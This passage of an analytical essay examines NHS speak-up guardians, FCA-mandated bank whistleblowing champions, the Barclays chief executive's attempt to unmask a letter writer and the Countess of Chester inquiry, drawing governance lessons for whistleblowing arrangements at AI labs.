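A guardian may receive few concerns only because they have no time to hear them. At Montgomery, a trust with about 7,000 staff, the guardian had six hours a week and received 22 concerns in a year. Senior leaders took this low number as a sign that the ordinary channels were working. When the guardian toured the hospital to publicise the role, staff on the first two wards raised so many concerns that she had to cancel the other visits.

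The table compares five of the six trusts. The counts cover the year from October 2018, except where it gives nine months.

| Trust | Staff | Guardian's time | How the trust chose the guardian | Line manager | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albany | About 5,000 | Half time, then full time after a year | Competition open to outsiders | Chief nurse | 101 in nine months |
| Olympia | About 2,300 | Two days a week | Internal, two people interviewed | Chief nurse | 84 |
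| Montgomery | About 7,000 | Six hours a week | Sole applicant, no interview | Senior guardian for several hospitals | 22 |
| Columbus | About 16,200 | Full time (predecessor had one day a week) | Internal, after an interview | Chief nurse | 223 |
| Providence | Over 4,500 | Three days a week | Open competition | Deputy director of people | 51 in nine months |

Guardians' hours don't fully explain how many concerns they receive. Olympia's guardian worked two days a week and received about 37 concerns per 1,000 staff, while the full-time guardian at Columbus received about 14. Counting methods also differ, since some guardians record every conversation while others leave out anything they pass straight to another department. These differences are unlikely to fully explain Montgomery's very low figure of three per 1,000, particularly after what happened on the wards.

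There is a reasonable case for combining the role with another job. Guardians who were also clinicians said that colleagues took them more seriously on clinical matters. One guardian who also advised on equality saw incident reports and bullying complaints that would not otherwise have reached her, and used them to find troubled departments. Another, who also held a senior post, got answers from managers easily, but some junior staff thought her too senior to approach.

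At an AI lab, a researcher who did the job part-time would understand the technical concerns better than most outsiders. But staff are likely to raise many of their safety concerns in the weeks before a model launch, when the researcher's own work is busiest. A full-time holder who can call on technical advisers avoids this clash.

Trusts have been slow to give guardians more time. In 2017, 51% of respondents to the National Guardian's Office had no protected time and 70% had a day a week or less. About half of the guardians Jones and colleagues interviewed had a day a week or less. Lorraine Turnell, who interviewed guardians for a master's degree, wrote for James and West in December 2024 that the proportion was still over half in the office's 2023 survey. The three groups differ, so the figures give only a rough trend, but they suggest that progress stalled after the first couple of years.

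### Jobs that conflict with the role

The 2017 survey report singled out human resources, where six per cent of respondents worked. The National Guardian's Office advised that guardians should take no part in managing staff performance or in human resources investigations. An employee who complains to the guardian may later face a disciplinary hearing, and a guardian from human resources might then know things the employee had told them in confidence. If the complaint is about how human resources handled an earlier case, that guardian would be judging close colleagues.

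Jones and colleagues' findings in the trusts support this advice. Many staff at Montgomery distrusted human resources and thought it sided with managers. One worker hesitated to report a manager's rudeness to the guardian because the manager had friends there and "it would get back to him". Another case went back and forth between human resources and line managers for two years.

In 2016, Providence placed its guardian in the human resources department, under a manager from that department. Information about two cases then apparently leaked, and some staff took their concerns to outside agencies because they did not trust the service to keep them confidential. The researchers could not establish exactly what had happened, so the leak may have been unrelated to the guardian's position in human resources. In 2018, the trust appointed a new guardian through open competition and gave the role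 three days a week instead of one.

Past experience in human resources can help a guardian without creating the conflict of interest that a current role there could. Olympia's guardian had learned the procedures as a director and used that knowledge to push cases through. She no longer ran the department, so she was not reviewing her own decisions.

Even a guardian who works outside human resources will handle cases that involve it, because so many concerns are about bullying or employment. Before Columbus appointed its guardian, a working group agreed that such matters were outside the role. Employment issues then made up 79% of the concerns. The guardian stayed involved in some of these cases because she thought they revealed a bad workplace culture, and human resources and the unions accused her of intruding. One executive spoke of "tanks on the lawn". At Albany, the guardian accompanied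 staff to meetings with human resources until executives told her she was behaving like a union representative.

Both trusts wrote the guardian's duties assuming that staff would mostly raise concerns about patients. A lab could make the same mistake by assuming that its researchers will raise only concerns about model safety. It should agree beforehand who handles a complaint that is partly about a manager and partly about a risk, and let the person in the speak-up role follow the case after passing it on.

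Other posts can conflict with the role too. The 2017 respondents included a company secretary, a non-executive director and a chair of the staff unions. The National Guardian's Office did not rule these out, but asked everyone with a second job to arrange another route for cases where the two roles conflicted. It also encouraged trusts to set up networks of volunteers staff could turn to instead.

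A simple test of a candidate is whether staff are likely to raise concerns about decisions that person makes in their other job. At an AI lab, this would exclude the executive who approves model releases, the lawyers who defend the company against employees, and human resources staff. It would probably exclude even the head of safety testing, because some of the most serious concerns could be that tests were too weak.

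### Who manages the guardian and who can remove them

A guardian's line manager approves their hours, assesses their performance and influences their next job. At Albany, Olympia and Columbus, the manager was the chief nurse, who was also the executive lead for speaking up. This gave each guardian a powerful ally. Albany's leaders doubled their guardian's hours when she showed them how long the work took. But a chief nurse is also responsible for nursing care, so when nurses raise concerns about it, the guardian may have to press their own manager for an answer.

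Providence tried to limit the manager's control over the guardian. The guardian still reported to the deputy director of people, whose directorate had replaced human resources, but she also had separate monthly meetings with the chief executive and the chair. Her manager told the researchers that she "wouldn't be so daft" as to tell the guardian how to handle cases. The arrangement worked well while the researchers were there, but it relied on the attitudes of three or four people. At Concord, the sixth trust, nearly all the leaders who had planned the guardian role left after a damning inspection, and development of the role stalled.

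Even well-regarded guardians can worry about their jobs. Olympia's guardian had been a director, knew the board well and had its respect, but still said that seriously challenging senior leaders felt "a bit scary and could mean being out of a job within a year".

Turnell's interviewees described worse experiences. Several called the role "career suicide", and some said colleagues had bullied them for doing it. Others said people had rewritten their reports to leaders or pressed them to reveal confidential information. Some considered legal action against their employers. Turnell did not say in the James and West article how many guardians took part, so we cannot tell how common these experiences are, but they show how an employer can put pressure on a guardian without dismissing them.

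Guardians may also get the least support where staff have the most to report. In 2017, 92% of respondents at trusts rated outstanding told the National Guardian’s Office that senior managers supported them, compared with 54% at trusts rated inadequate. Both groups were small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Overall, 86% of respondents had direct access to the chief executive and 76% to the non-executive director responsible for speaking up, but only 55% presented their reports to the board in person.

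Some trusts misunderstood what independence requires. Leaders at Olympia preferred their guardian to avoid internal meetings so that she would not become too involved, and her two days a week left little time for them anyway. She became lonely and rather cut off, heard little about the rest of the organisation, and had little influence on it through her reports. Jones and colleagues concluded that the pursuit of independence had led to detachment. A guardian needs protection from interference in cases, pay and career, but still has to know what is happening in the organisation.

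The banking commission proposed that a non-executive should have to approve any disciplinary action against a whistleblower. The same safeguard would suit the person who receives whistleblowers' concerns. A manager could still approve this person's leave and expenses, while non-executives decided on pay, discipline and dismissal, and recorded their reasons. Fixing the length of the appointment in advance would also help, because an organisation can otherwise quietly remove an awkward guardian by "restructuring" the post.

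A few NHS organisations hire a guardian from an outside company instead of employing one directly. According to Turnell, these external guardians handled about one in 12 cases. Their careers do not depend on the trust's managers, though the trust can still end the contract. But they are less likely to know the staff, and guardians have repeatedly said that familiarity brings people to them. Turnell found strong feelings about the two models and thought a firm conclusion would need more research.

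### Money, a private room and support

Two-thirds of the 2017 respondents had no specific budget beyond pay, and another 24% did not know whether they had one. Guardians needed only small sums. One told Jones and colleagues that she had about £4,000 a year for publicity and events, and another said managing her own small budget kept a healthy distance from her manager. Guardians without a budget had to ask for every expense. One waited months for permission to print leaflets, and another secretly paid for materials from her other job's budget.

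Many guardians also lacked a private place to talk. One met staff wherever she could, and ended up standing in the rain while someone told her about a concern. She described this as one of the last straws before she resigned.

Guardians disagreed about where their office should be. One turned down a room on the executive corridor because she could not imagine a junior employee going there to speak up. The guardian at Columbus accepted a room there, and the chief executive said being close by made it easier for her to raise issues with him. She wore her clinical uniform on posters so that staff would not take her for a manager. An organisation can meet both needs with a desk near the leaders and a room elsewhere for confidential meetings.

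Bank champions can get advice more easily than guardians, at least on paper, because they can consult independent lawyers. Guardians told Turnell that they lacked help with complex cases, and some had appeared as witnesses in employment tribunals. Anyone who handles such cases at an AI lab will need a lawyer who does not also act for the company, and a budget to consult one without asking the executives.

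The work is often distressing. Guardians mostly hear bad news, and confidentiality prevents them from discussing it with colleagues. Some guardians interviewed had migraines or could not sleep. One said she would have left about a year earlier without the therapist her trust provided. Another said that colleagues had bullied her and labelled her a troublemaker, and that she no longer felt able to continue.

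More resources helped but did not remove the strain. The guardian at Columbus worked full time and had her own budget, administrative help, supervision and counselling. After months of hard cases and disputes over her role, she still said she felt numb, less compassionate and "probably burnt out". Someone in this position may benefit more from a second guardian to share the cases than from another hour of counselling.

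### What the researchers recommended and what changed

Jones and colleagues recommended that every trust consider the following as a minimum:

- a full-time guardian
- a budget for the role
- psychological support specifically for the guardian
- a dedicated place to work
- a standard national system for recording concerns.

They said that a trust offering less should consider explaining why, and that the Care Quality Commission should consider looking at guardians' resources when it inspects a trust's leadership. They also wanted leaders to agree early on the role's purpose, back it with clear policies and review it often. Albany and Columbus did best at reviewing the role, because both noticed that they had got the hours wrong at first and corrected them.

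The case for a full-time guardian everywhere is plausible but unproven. The researchers did not measure whether patients were safer or staff better protected where guardians had more time, and they thought it pointless to compare guardians' performance across trusts because the trusts had set up the role so differently. They relied on what guardians told them and on what they saw in six places. A small organisation may not need a guardian five days a week, but the evidence is strong enough that the organisation should have to explain why less time would be sufficient.

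The NIHR later reported that the National Guardian's Office had changed its guidance because of the findings, but did not say which parts. It also said the study had informed NHS guidance in Wales and United Nations guidance on whistleblowing. The 2022 guide makes the executive lead responsible for fair recruitment and enough capacity. These duties match two of the study's concerns, though they may have had other causes too.

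Guardians were still reporting the same shortages three years later. *Nine out of ten guardians would recommend role to others* (National Guardian's Office, 2025) summarised a survey run from 19 May to 13 June 2025. Nine in ten respondents would recommend the job, and many called it rewarding or a privilege. But many lacked enough protected time to meet staff and manage their cases, and poor funding, workspace and communications support were holding back their work. They wanted more authority to challenge bad practice. Many also thought the recommended minimum salary, a middle grade on the NHS scale, was too low for a job that involves influencing a board.

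The office's summary gives neither the number of respondents nor the share who lacked time, so the results can't be compared precisely with those of 2017. The headline figure also probably overstates guardians' enthusiasm, because the survey covered only those still serving and not those who had already resigned in frustration. The answers do suggest that people can value this work highly while their employers make it hard to do.

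### How banks filled the champion's role

The best official evidence on champions is the FCA's November 2018 review, *Retail and Wholesale Banking*, published just over two years after the full whistleblowing rules took effect. The regulator examined policies, annual reports, training and the champion's role at a range of retail banks, which serve the public, and some wholesale banks, which mainly serve companies and other institutions.

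Every firm had appointed a champion whom the FCA considered suitably senior and independent. Most champions understood their responsibilities. Some had asked for reviews of their bank's arrangements, and at one firm the champion had contacted some whistleblowers to find out whether they had suffered for speaking up. The FCA concluded that champions were providing independent oversight and raising the profile of whistleblowing.

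It found more problems in the arrangements that the champions were supposed to oversee. Many firms had not fully implemented the rules or given them enough thought. Most needed to improve and document their investigation procedures so that staff would assess and escalate concerns consistently. Some had wrongly told employees to report internally before going to the FCA. Others were only then preparing their first annual report for the board, and some existing reports contained too little analysis.

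The late reports show that a bank can appoint a senior, independent director as champion and still not have a working system. Overseeing the annual report is one of the few specific tasks the FCA gives a champion, so at those banks the champion either had not noticed that the report was missing or had not persuaded managers to write it.

One bank went well beyond the rules by checking whistleblowers' employment records for 12 to 18 months after investigating their concerns, to see whether anyone had victimised them. Setting a time limit avoided a problem raised by critics of the FCA's draft rules, who had complained that such monitoring would have no clear end. The checks would catch a poor appraisal or a blocked promotion within that period, but not exclusion by colleagues, which personnel files don't record.

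The review is weaker evidence than its confident findings suggest. The FCA did not publish how many banks it reviewed, so "most" could mean 6 out of 10 or 28 out of 30. It did not explain how it judged a champion's independence, and it reported no accounts from whistleblowers. It still concluded that its rules were helping firms to treat whistleblowers fairly and protect them. Policies and annual reports can't establish that, and the FCA was assessing its own rules. The FCA has labelled the review historical since August 2025, so it is best read as a description of the progress banks had made by 2018.

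### A part-time director and a dependent employee

Some campaigners doubt that a bank employee can do the job. Georgina Halford-Hall, chief executive of the charity-funded group WhistleblowersUK, told Euromoney's *Whistleblowing* in early 2018 that her organisation was "very sceptical" of champions employed by the bank, and that many came from management and had no background in whistleblowing. She made the same criticism of NHS guardians. She also said that a senior FCA employee had compared the champion to a chocolate frying pan, though the remark is second-hand and anonymous.

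Francesca West, who ran the whistleblowing charity Public Concern at Work, was more hopeful. She thought the idea looked good on paper and that people would need time to trust it. Her charity sold training to banks, so she too had an interest, but the rules were less than two years old, and her view that it was early to judge was fair.

Halford-Hall's objection is serious, but payment affects the two roles differently. A non-executive director often has other work and may be able to afford to lose one board seat. The champion's greater weakness is a lack of information. An unnamed industry expert told Euromoney that champions might work only one day a week or a few days a month. In that time they mostly read what managers send them, and those managers may be the people whose handling of concerns is in question. Even an honest champion can therefore pass unfounded reassurance on to the board.

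A guardian, by contrast, may know exactly what is wrong, because staff tell the guardian things that managers would prefer to leave out of a report. But the employer controls the guardian's hours, pay and prospects, so a guardian who needs the job has reason to soften what they report. Turnell heard of guardians who played down the number or type of cases, or felt pressure to, to avoid giving leaders bad news.

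These weaknesses need different remedies. A champion needs sources of information that managers don't control, such as conversations with people who have used the service, an outside review or regular private meetings with whoever receives the concerns. A guardian needs protected hours and a non-executive who can stop managers from punishing the guardian. If an organisation appoints both, the guardian can tell the champion what staff have said, and the champion can protect the guardian's job.

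AI labs that pay staff or directors partly in shares have an additional problem, because someone with a large stake could lose money by passing on a concern that delays a launch. Paying the holder of a speak-up role, and the director who oversees them, a fixed fee or salary instead of shares would remove that conflict.

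## Handling a concern about the chief executive or other leaders

Nearly everyone who runs a speak-up system works for the chief executive. If a concern is about the chief executive, they have to investigate their own boss, who is well placed to find out how the investigation is going. This is the hardest kind of concern for a champion or guardian to handle, and two well-documented British cases went badly. At Barclays, the chief executive tried to unmask the author of a letter that criticised him. At the Countess of Chester Hospital, executives resisted doctors who suspected a nurse of deliberately harming babies.

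### Barclays: the search for a letter writer

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. According to a Barclays governance supplement, the bank made Mike Ashley, a non-executive director, its whistleblowers' champion in March 2016. Barclays already had a whistleblowing team in its compliance department and a policy that protected anonymous employees. The policy's one exception allowed the bank to look for an author if the team found that the allegations were both false and malicious. In practice, the compliance department made that decision.

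According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2018), the formal penalty decision against Staley, a Barclays director received an anonymous letter on 21 June 2016 from "John Q. Public", who claimed to represent a long-term shareholder. The letter raised concerns about a senior recruit, how Barclays had hired him, and how Staley had dealt with personal issues involving the recruit at a previous employer. The writer said other directors were getting copies, but did not include Staley among them. Compliance had the letter that day and considered it a whistleblowing case.

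Staley had a copy of the letter within two days. New York's financial regulator, which also investigated because Barclays has a branch there, later found that the letter had circulated among senior managers when it should have gone only to the whistleblowing team (BBC, *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*). On 23 June two senior colleagues asked Staley to address the board. He told the directors that the personal issues were old, that he had not made the decision to hire the man, and that the man was still a good hire. The board therefore heard a defence from one of the people accused well before the investigators had reached any findings. Staley also emailed the letter to a friend outside the bank.

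A second letter reached the bank's New York office on 24 June. It made similar allegations, but its writers said they were Barclays employees. Staley thought the same people had probably written both letters, and that they were outsiders who wanted to damage his recruitment plans. He accepted that the policy might protect the second letter because its writers claimed to be staff, but decided that it did not protect the first. On 28 June he asked the bank's security department to find out who "John Q. Public" was. (Barclays later said that this first request covered both letters.) His distinction made little sense even on his own theory, because if the same people wrote both letters, identifying who wrote the first would also identify who wrote the second.

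The next day Staley met the heads of compliance, legal and human resources, and his chief of staff. They advised him not to try to find out who wrote the letters, and said compliance might consider them whistleblowing, in which case he should stay out of it. Staley was frustrated but agreed. The whistleblowing team told the security department that tracing an anonymous author was unacceptable, and the search, which had barely begun, stopped.

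It restarted twelve days later because of a phone call. On 7 July Staley's office asked whether the letters were still whistleblowing cases, and the whistleblowing team confirmed that they were. Neither Staley nor his office could later remember whether he was told. On 8 July compliance told him by phone that the allegations about the hiring process seemed unsubstantiated, that the investigation had not formally finished, and that it would not try to identify an author in this situation. Staley took this to mean that the first letter no longer counted as whistleblowing and that he could do as he liked about it. He did not check this or tell compliance what he was planning.

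New York's regulator described a much blunter warning. *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant* (Hamblin, 2019) summarises its finding that the head of the whistleblowing team urged Staley not to look for the authors and came away thinking he had agreed. Nobody in compliance wrote this down. The PRA found that compliance did record the call, but noted only that it had updated Staley and had no further concerns. The New York account makes an honest misunderstanding harder to believe, but without a proper note of the conversation it is difficult to tell which account is right.

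On 11 July Staley told the security department that he had clearance. He told no one on the board or in compliance. Barclays staff in the United States then sought help from the Postal Inspection Service, which investigates mail crime. According to Hamblin, they described the letter as "a threat to the bank" that involved "potential criminal activity", though they had no evidence of a crime. By 27 July Staley knew when and where the author had bought the postage, and what it had cost. The next day he attended a board meeting that approved new terms of reference for the audit committee, requiring it to ensure that the bank could handle disclosures from anyone, including anonymous ones.

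The security department tried and failed to get video footage of the purchase. On 3 August it told Staley that it could not identify the author. He asked whether there was any way to reply to the person, and learned two days later that there was not. The whistleblowing team later found the allegations in both letters unsubstantiated.

### How the board found out, and what the champion knew

The directors learned of the search early in 2017, about five months after it ended, and only because an employee had raised a concern about the bank's whistleblowing procedures. They hired an outside law firm, Simmons & Simmons. Gerry Grimstone, the deputy chairman and senior independent director, led the investigation for the board (Toh, 2017, *Barclays’ CEO Is Under Investigation After He Tried to Identify a Whistleblower*). In March the bank notified the FCA and PRA.

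This was a much better way to handle an allegation against a chief executive than inviting him to explain himself to the board. The directors could have done the same in June 2016, when the first letter arrived.

The PRA did not say in its notice what Ashley, the champion, knew or did. It mentioned the champion only in its summaries of the rules and in the title of the "Whistleblowers' Champion Monthly Report". As a director, Ashley may have had a copy of the first letter and heard Staley's defence of it. He probably did not know about the search, because the board said it first heard of the search in 2017.

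That summer Ashley's role as champion was still mainly to oversee preparations for the full rules, so it would be unfair to fault him for a task he hadn't been given. But the managers who talked Staley out of his first attempt had good reason to tell a non-executive about it, and the PRA recorded no sign that any of them did. They all ranked below Staley. If one of them had called Ashley or the chairman on 29 June, someone with the standing to restrain a chief executive would have known to watch for a second attempt.

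The monthly report caused a different problem. On 5 July the whistleblowing team sent Staley the June edition, which listed both letters as linked cases. The report was named after the person who was supposed to guarantee the system's independence, but it went to someone accused in two of the cases it described. It could have done some good here, because it gave Staley written notice that both cases were open. In another case it might have shown an accused executive how much the investigators knew.

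### The penalties, and why Staley kept his job

In April 2017 Barclays announced that Staley had "honestly, but mistakenly" believed he was allowed to identify the author. The board reprimanded him, promised to cut his bonus and declared its unanimous confidence in him.

The regulators finished in May 2018. The PRA set Staley's fine at 10% of his income over the previous year, or £458,900, then reduced it by 30% to £321,230 because he settled early. The FCA imposed a nearly identical fine, bringing the total to £642,430. *Barclays CEO fined $1.5 million for trying to unmask whistleblower* (White and Jones, 2018) reports that Barclays also cut his 2016 pay by £500,000, and that no sitting chief executive of a major British bank had been fined in this way before. The two fines and the pay cut together came to about a quarter of the year's income that the PRA had used in its calculation.

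Staley stayed in his post. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Regulators Fine Barclays’ CEO for Errors of Judgement* (2018) pointed out that the regulators could have imposed sanctions that removed him. They found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but not that he had lacked integrity. The PRA put his conduct at the lower end of seriousness for a breach of that rule. It was a single, short incident, and Barclays lost no money. The PRA also gave him credit for stepping aside when colleagues told him to.

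That last point is hard to accept, given that he started again twelve days later and told the security department he had permission. He failed because there was no usable video of someone buying stamps, and the PRA itself thought that the damage to whistleblowing at Barclays would have been high if he had succeeded.

Opinion on the board's decision to keep Staley was divided from the start. Anna Birtwistle, an employment lawyer quoted in GoodCorporation's *Barclays whistleblower case sparks calls for more protection* (2024), which reproduces a 2017 newspaper article, found it difficult to reconcile the board's confidence in him with its stated commitment to whistleblowing. Swabey, who worked for a professional body for governance specialists, thought in *Lessons to be learned* (2017) that Staley had clearly been wrong to reopen the matter, but that Barclays and its chairman had "got it about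 right so far". Birtwistle arguably had the better argument, even if the regulators were right that Staley was careless, because an employee deciding whether to report a senior manager will pay more attention to whether leaders who broke conduct rules kept their jobs than to which rules they broke.

The regulators also imposed special requirements on the bank, which the Bank of England called the first of their kind. Until the end of 2020, Barclays' champions had to attest personally each year that its whistleblowing systems and controls were sound. The PRA's *Written Notice* (2018) also required Barclays to report each year every whistleblowing case against a senior manager or director, every attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower, and every complaint of retaliation, with the whistleblowing team's records attached. It required the champion to confirm that senior managers and directors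 had done the bank's whistleblowing training. It allowed the head of compliance or an executive director to sign if the champion was absent, which somewhat weakened the attestation as a personal guarantee from a non-executive.

These reports let someone outside the bank see each case against its leaders, and an AI lab could do the same by sending this information to an outside body. But the requirement had a gap, because Staley hid his second attempt from compliance. The whistleblowing team's records would not have shown it, so a champion who relied on them could have signed in good faith. The champion would have needed to check the security department's records.

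New York's regulator fined Barclays $15 million in December 2018 and put more of the blame on the board. According to KYC360's *New Lessons from the Barclays Whistleblowing Case* (2019), the regulator found that the directors were entitled to ask Staley about the letter but should then have kept him away from the investigation. Barclays had no procedure for handling allegations against senior management. Its annual whistleblowing training covered all staff except the most senior managers and the directors.

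### Countess of Chester: consultants against executives

In June 2016, in the same week that Staley first went to the security department, doctors and managers at the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England were arguing about a nurse, Lucy Letby. More babies than usual had died in the hospital's neonatal unit in 2015 and 2016. A court later convicted Letby of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder six others. The government then set up a public inquiry under Lady Justice Thirlwall, a senior judge. The Thirlwall Inquiry published *The Report* on 15 September 2026.

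Thirlwall did not re-examine the convictions, and took care not to interfere with the work of the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which looks into possible miscarriages of justice. Whether the convictions are sound matters less than one might expect for the handling of concerns, because the executives could not have known in 2016 whether the doctors were right. A prompt police investigation would have been the best way both to protect the babies and to clear the nurse if she was innocent.

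Yvette Cooper, the health secretary, summarised the findings for Parliament in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026). Clinicians raised the possibility of deliberate harm early on. Nobody at any level invoked safeguarding, the procedures for protecting children and vulnerable adults from harm, apparently because they didn't think it applied when the suspect was a member of staff. The trust should have gone to the police much earlier, and some babies would have lived if it had acted sooner.

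The consultants' concerns stalled when they reached the executives. *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* (Ham, 2026) highlights the inquiry's criticism of the chief executive, the medical director and the nursing director. None of them was willing to take the paediatricians seriously, and the inquiry found that they had acted to protect the hospital's reputation. It also criticised them for obstructing a police investigation and accused the chief executive of "spin".

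In July 2016 the trust downgraded the unit and moved Letby to other work. It also asked the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, the professional body for children's doctors, to carry out a review. Thirlwall found that the college should have realised as soon as it was engaged that this was a matter for the police. The Care Quality Commission, which inspected the hospital in February 2016, had not asked the right questions either.

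Letby, meanwhile, brought a formal grievance and won it. By early 2017 she was exploring a return to clinical work, and the chief executive, Tony Chambers, had asked the consultants to attend a mediation session with her, according to an account of the inquiry's hearings shared by Patient Safety Learning. Mediation is a reasonable way to settle a quarrel between colleagues, but using it here meant handling the consultants' suspicion of murder as that kind of dispute.

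The case does not show that the guardian role failed, because NHS trusts did not have to have a guardian until October 2016. By then the doctors had been worried for about a year, the trust had already moved Letby, and the executives had committed to handling the matter without the police. A guardian who started that autumn would have been asking the executives to reverse a decision they had been defending for months.

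It is uncertain whether an established guardian would have done better. A guardian could have gone to the chair, NHS England or the Care Quality Commission, and would at least have kept an independent record of what the doctors said and when. But the chair, Sir Duncan Nichol, still told the inquiry years later that Chambers's conduct did not meet the threshold for failing the "fit and proper person" test that directors must pass. Ham thought Thirlwall had said too little about the board, whose job was to hold those three executives to account. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Training and regulation of managers* describes non-executives who included accountants and businesspeople, and annual reports that strongly emphasised finance. Directors with that background would have depended heavily on the medical director to tell them whether the paediatricians' concerns were justified.

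### What Thirlwall recommended about raising suspicions

The most relevant of the Thirlwall Inquiry's 17 recommendations is for a one-page protocol on what managers should do when someone suspects a healthcare professional of deliberately harming a patient. NHS England must produce it by the end of March 2027. Under the Inquiry's *Recommendations*, managers must act at once on any concern raised in good faith, even if they don't believe it or the person raising it is unsure. They may decline to act only if the concern is obviously irrational or malicious, and they must record that judgement.

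This removes the discretion that the executives in Chester misused. It will also harm some innocent staff, who will be moved from their posts during investigations, but the protocol allows this because the alternative is to leave patients at risk. The balance would be different for less serious allegations.

Barclays' policy had a similar exception for malice, and Staley was convinced he was dealing with malice. A leader who is accused, or whose friend is accused, will often think the same, so the exception is safe only if someone else decides whether it applies.

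Thirlwall also wanted every NHS hospital contract to require staff to follow the protocol. The FCA and PRA had rejected a similar but broader duty for bankers. Their objection is weaker here because suspected deliberate harm to patients is a much narrower category.

Another recommendation is a fixed route for worrying data on deaths to reach senior management. That would not have been enough in Chester, where senior management already knew. Thirlwall's proposal for neonatal data is stronger, because the person responsible would report to the board at least every six months and would tell the board and the medical director immediately about anything urgent.

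Evidence at a January 2025 hearing of the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025) included proposals for a review of whether the organisations where guardians work should employ them, and for a single body responsible for enforcement. Cooper promised a full government response to the inquiry's report and highlighted the recommendations on safeguarding.

### Keeping the leader out of the case

At Barclays, Staley's exclusion depended on his own judgement and on subordinates who were prepared to remind him. Exclusion should instead be automatic and begin when the concern arrives. Whoever receives the concern notes the people it names, and from then on none of them sees the letter, the case file or any report that mentions the case, including routine monthly summaries. The people named keep the right to answer the allegations, but the investigator decides when to ask them and how much to show them.

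A list of names would have covered Staley, but not the executives in Chester, because the doctors' original allegation was about a nurse. The executives developed a conflict of interest later, as each month they delayed made referring the case to the police more awkward for them. The list therefore also has to include anyone whose earlier handling of the concern is now in question. At an AI lab, if a researcher reports a dangerous test result and the head of safety dismisses it, someone else should decide what happens when the researcher raises it again.

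The investigator then needs to report to someone whom the excluded person cannot promote, pay or dismiss. For a concern about the chief executive, that is normally the chair or the senior independent director, with outside lawyers investigating, as at Barclays in 2017. Someone else must be designated to take over if the chair is named in the concern or is too close to the chief executive. At any company where a founder is both chair and chief executive, the person in the speak-up role should be able to go straight to a named non-executive director.

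Outside lawyers act for the company, not for the person who raised the concern, and they answer the questions the company asks. The Royal College's review in Chester shows that bringing in an outside body can delay the right step as easily as lead to it. Staff should still be free to go to a regulator or the police during an internal inquiry, and the speak-up holder should tell them so.

### Controlling attempts to identify someone

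Barclays' rule on anonymity was reasonable, but in practice the security department could break it on the chief executive's word. By Hamblin's account, the head of the whistleblowing team had already told the head of information security not to continue without express approval from compliance. When Staley said he had clearance, nobody asked to see it. His chief of staff, who had attended the meeting of 29 June, did not object either.

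A lab could require written authorisation from the person running the case before anyone searches for the author of a concern, with the security team getting it directly from that person. An instruction from an executive, however senior, would then have no effect, and junior staff would have a rule to point to when they refused. If the concern is about the chief executive or the head of compliance, a non-executive should also have to approve the search. Every request, including those refused, should go into a log that the champion reads.

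AI labs need this more than banks do. To trace a whistleblower, Staley's team had to ask postal inspectors about stamps, whereas a lab's security staff can often search messages, document histories and access records in an afternoon. They also have good reason to search, because labs have valuable secrets to protect. A leak investigation could easily expose someone who had raised a safety concern, even if nobody intended it to. Somebody outside the executive team should check whether a leak investigation overlaps with an open case before it begins.

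Searching for the sender of an anonymous message will be justified in rare cases, such as when the message threatens violence. But people readily claim such a justification, as the Barclays staff did when they spoke of "potential criminal activity", so whoever approves a search should record the evidence that justifies it.

### Putting it in writing

A two-line email on 8 July 2016 might have prevented the second search by stating that both letters were still whistleblowing cases and that Staley must not try to find out who wrote them. If he had searched anyway, the regulators would have had far better evidence on whether he was careless or dishonest.

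Any conversation with an excluded leader about a case should be followed the same day by a message of this kind, copied to the non-executive in charge. Decisions to do nothing should also be recorded, with the reason and the name of the person who decided. Executives may think harder about not referring a suspicion of deliberate harm if they have to sign a statement that they considered it and chose not to refer it. The record also gives the person who raised the concern a specific decision to challenge.

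None of this settles what happens to patients, or to a product, during the inquiry. Suppose an engineer at an AI lab reports that the chief executive has ignored a failed safety test in order to launch a model next week. Keeping the chief executive out of the investigation achieves little if they can still launch the model. The non-executives would also have to take over the launch decision, or at least be able to postpone the launch until they had heard from the engineer.

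## Finding out whether staff trust the role

Procedures for handling concerns help only if people raise concerns. An organisation can count the people who use its speak-up service, but most of those who distrust the service stay away and so don't appear in its records. For finance, the fullest figures come from a charity's advice line. The NHS has a national count of cases and a yearly staff survey, and the two have suggested different conclusions.

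### What finance workers told an advice line

Protect, the whistleblowing charity formerly called Public Concern at Work, runs a free and confidential advice line. In 2012 it studied finance workers' experiences to find out why so few had spoken up before the crash and over Libor. Its follow-up, *Silence in the City 2* (2020), covers 352 finance workers who contacted the line between January 2017 and December 2019, the first three full years of the FCA's whistleblowing rules.

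Ninety-three per cent of callers had raised their concern inside the firm, up from 78% in 2012, which Protect saw as a sign of more trust in internal arrangements. Most callers reported bad outcomes, according to *The state of whistleblowing in the financial services sector*, a summary by the employment law firm BDBF. Managers had victimised or disciplined 31% of them, about nine percentage points more than in 2012. Another 22% had lost their jobs, 12% had resigned, 4% had been mistreated by colleagues and 1% were suspended. The remaining 30% said nothing had happened, and no callers reported being thanked.

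Outcomes for the concerns themselves were little better. A third of callers said the firm had ignored their concern, and 14% said the firm had denied it. Only 15% said the firm had admitted the problem or that it had been resolved. Three-quarters had received no feedback. When callers told their employer about victimisation, 58% of employers did nothing and 24% rejected the complaint.

The study also has rare evidence on whether people approach champions. Eleven per cent of callers took their concern first to the whistleblowing champion "or equivalent", compared with 28% who went to their line manager and 24% who went to a director. Nobody tried a hotline first. The FCA had dropped its expectation that staff could approach the champion after firms called it unrealistic, yet some callers did approach a champion or someone in an equivalent role. It is unclear how many reached an actual champion,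 because "equivalent" could cover a whistleblowing officer in compliance.

These percentages describe callers to a legal advice line, not finance workers in general. People ring such a line when something has gone wrong or they fear it will. An analyst whose manager thanked her and fixed the problem has no reason to call, and one who decided to keep quiet probably won't either. The callers were also fairly senior, with 39% in managerial posts or above. Some probably worked for firms that had no duty to appoint a champion because they were too small for the binding rules to apply.

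The kind of person who calls Protect may have changed between the two studies, so their results may not be comparable even though both drew on people who sought its help. Suppose 100 people call in the first period, of whom 25 have suffered retaliation and 75 only want to know how to report something. Banks then publish clear procedures, and 50 of the 75 no longer need to ask. The line now gets 50 calls, and the share reporting retaliation has doubled from 25% to 50%, though the number is still 25. The rise in internal reporting may not reflect greater trust either, because the rules made firms train their staff, and more people may simply have known where to report.

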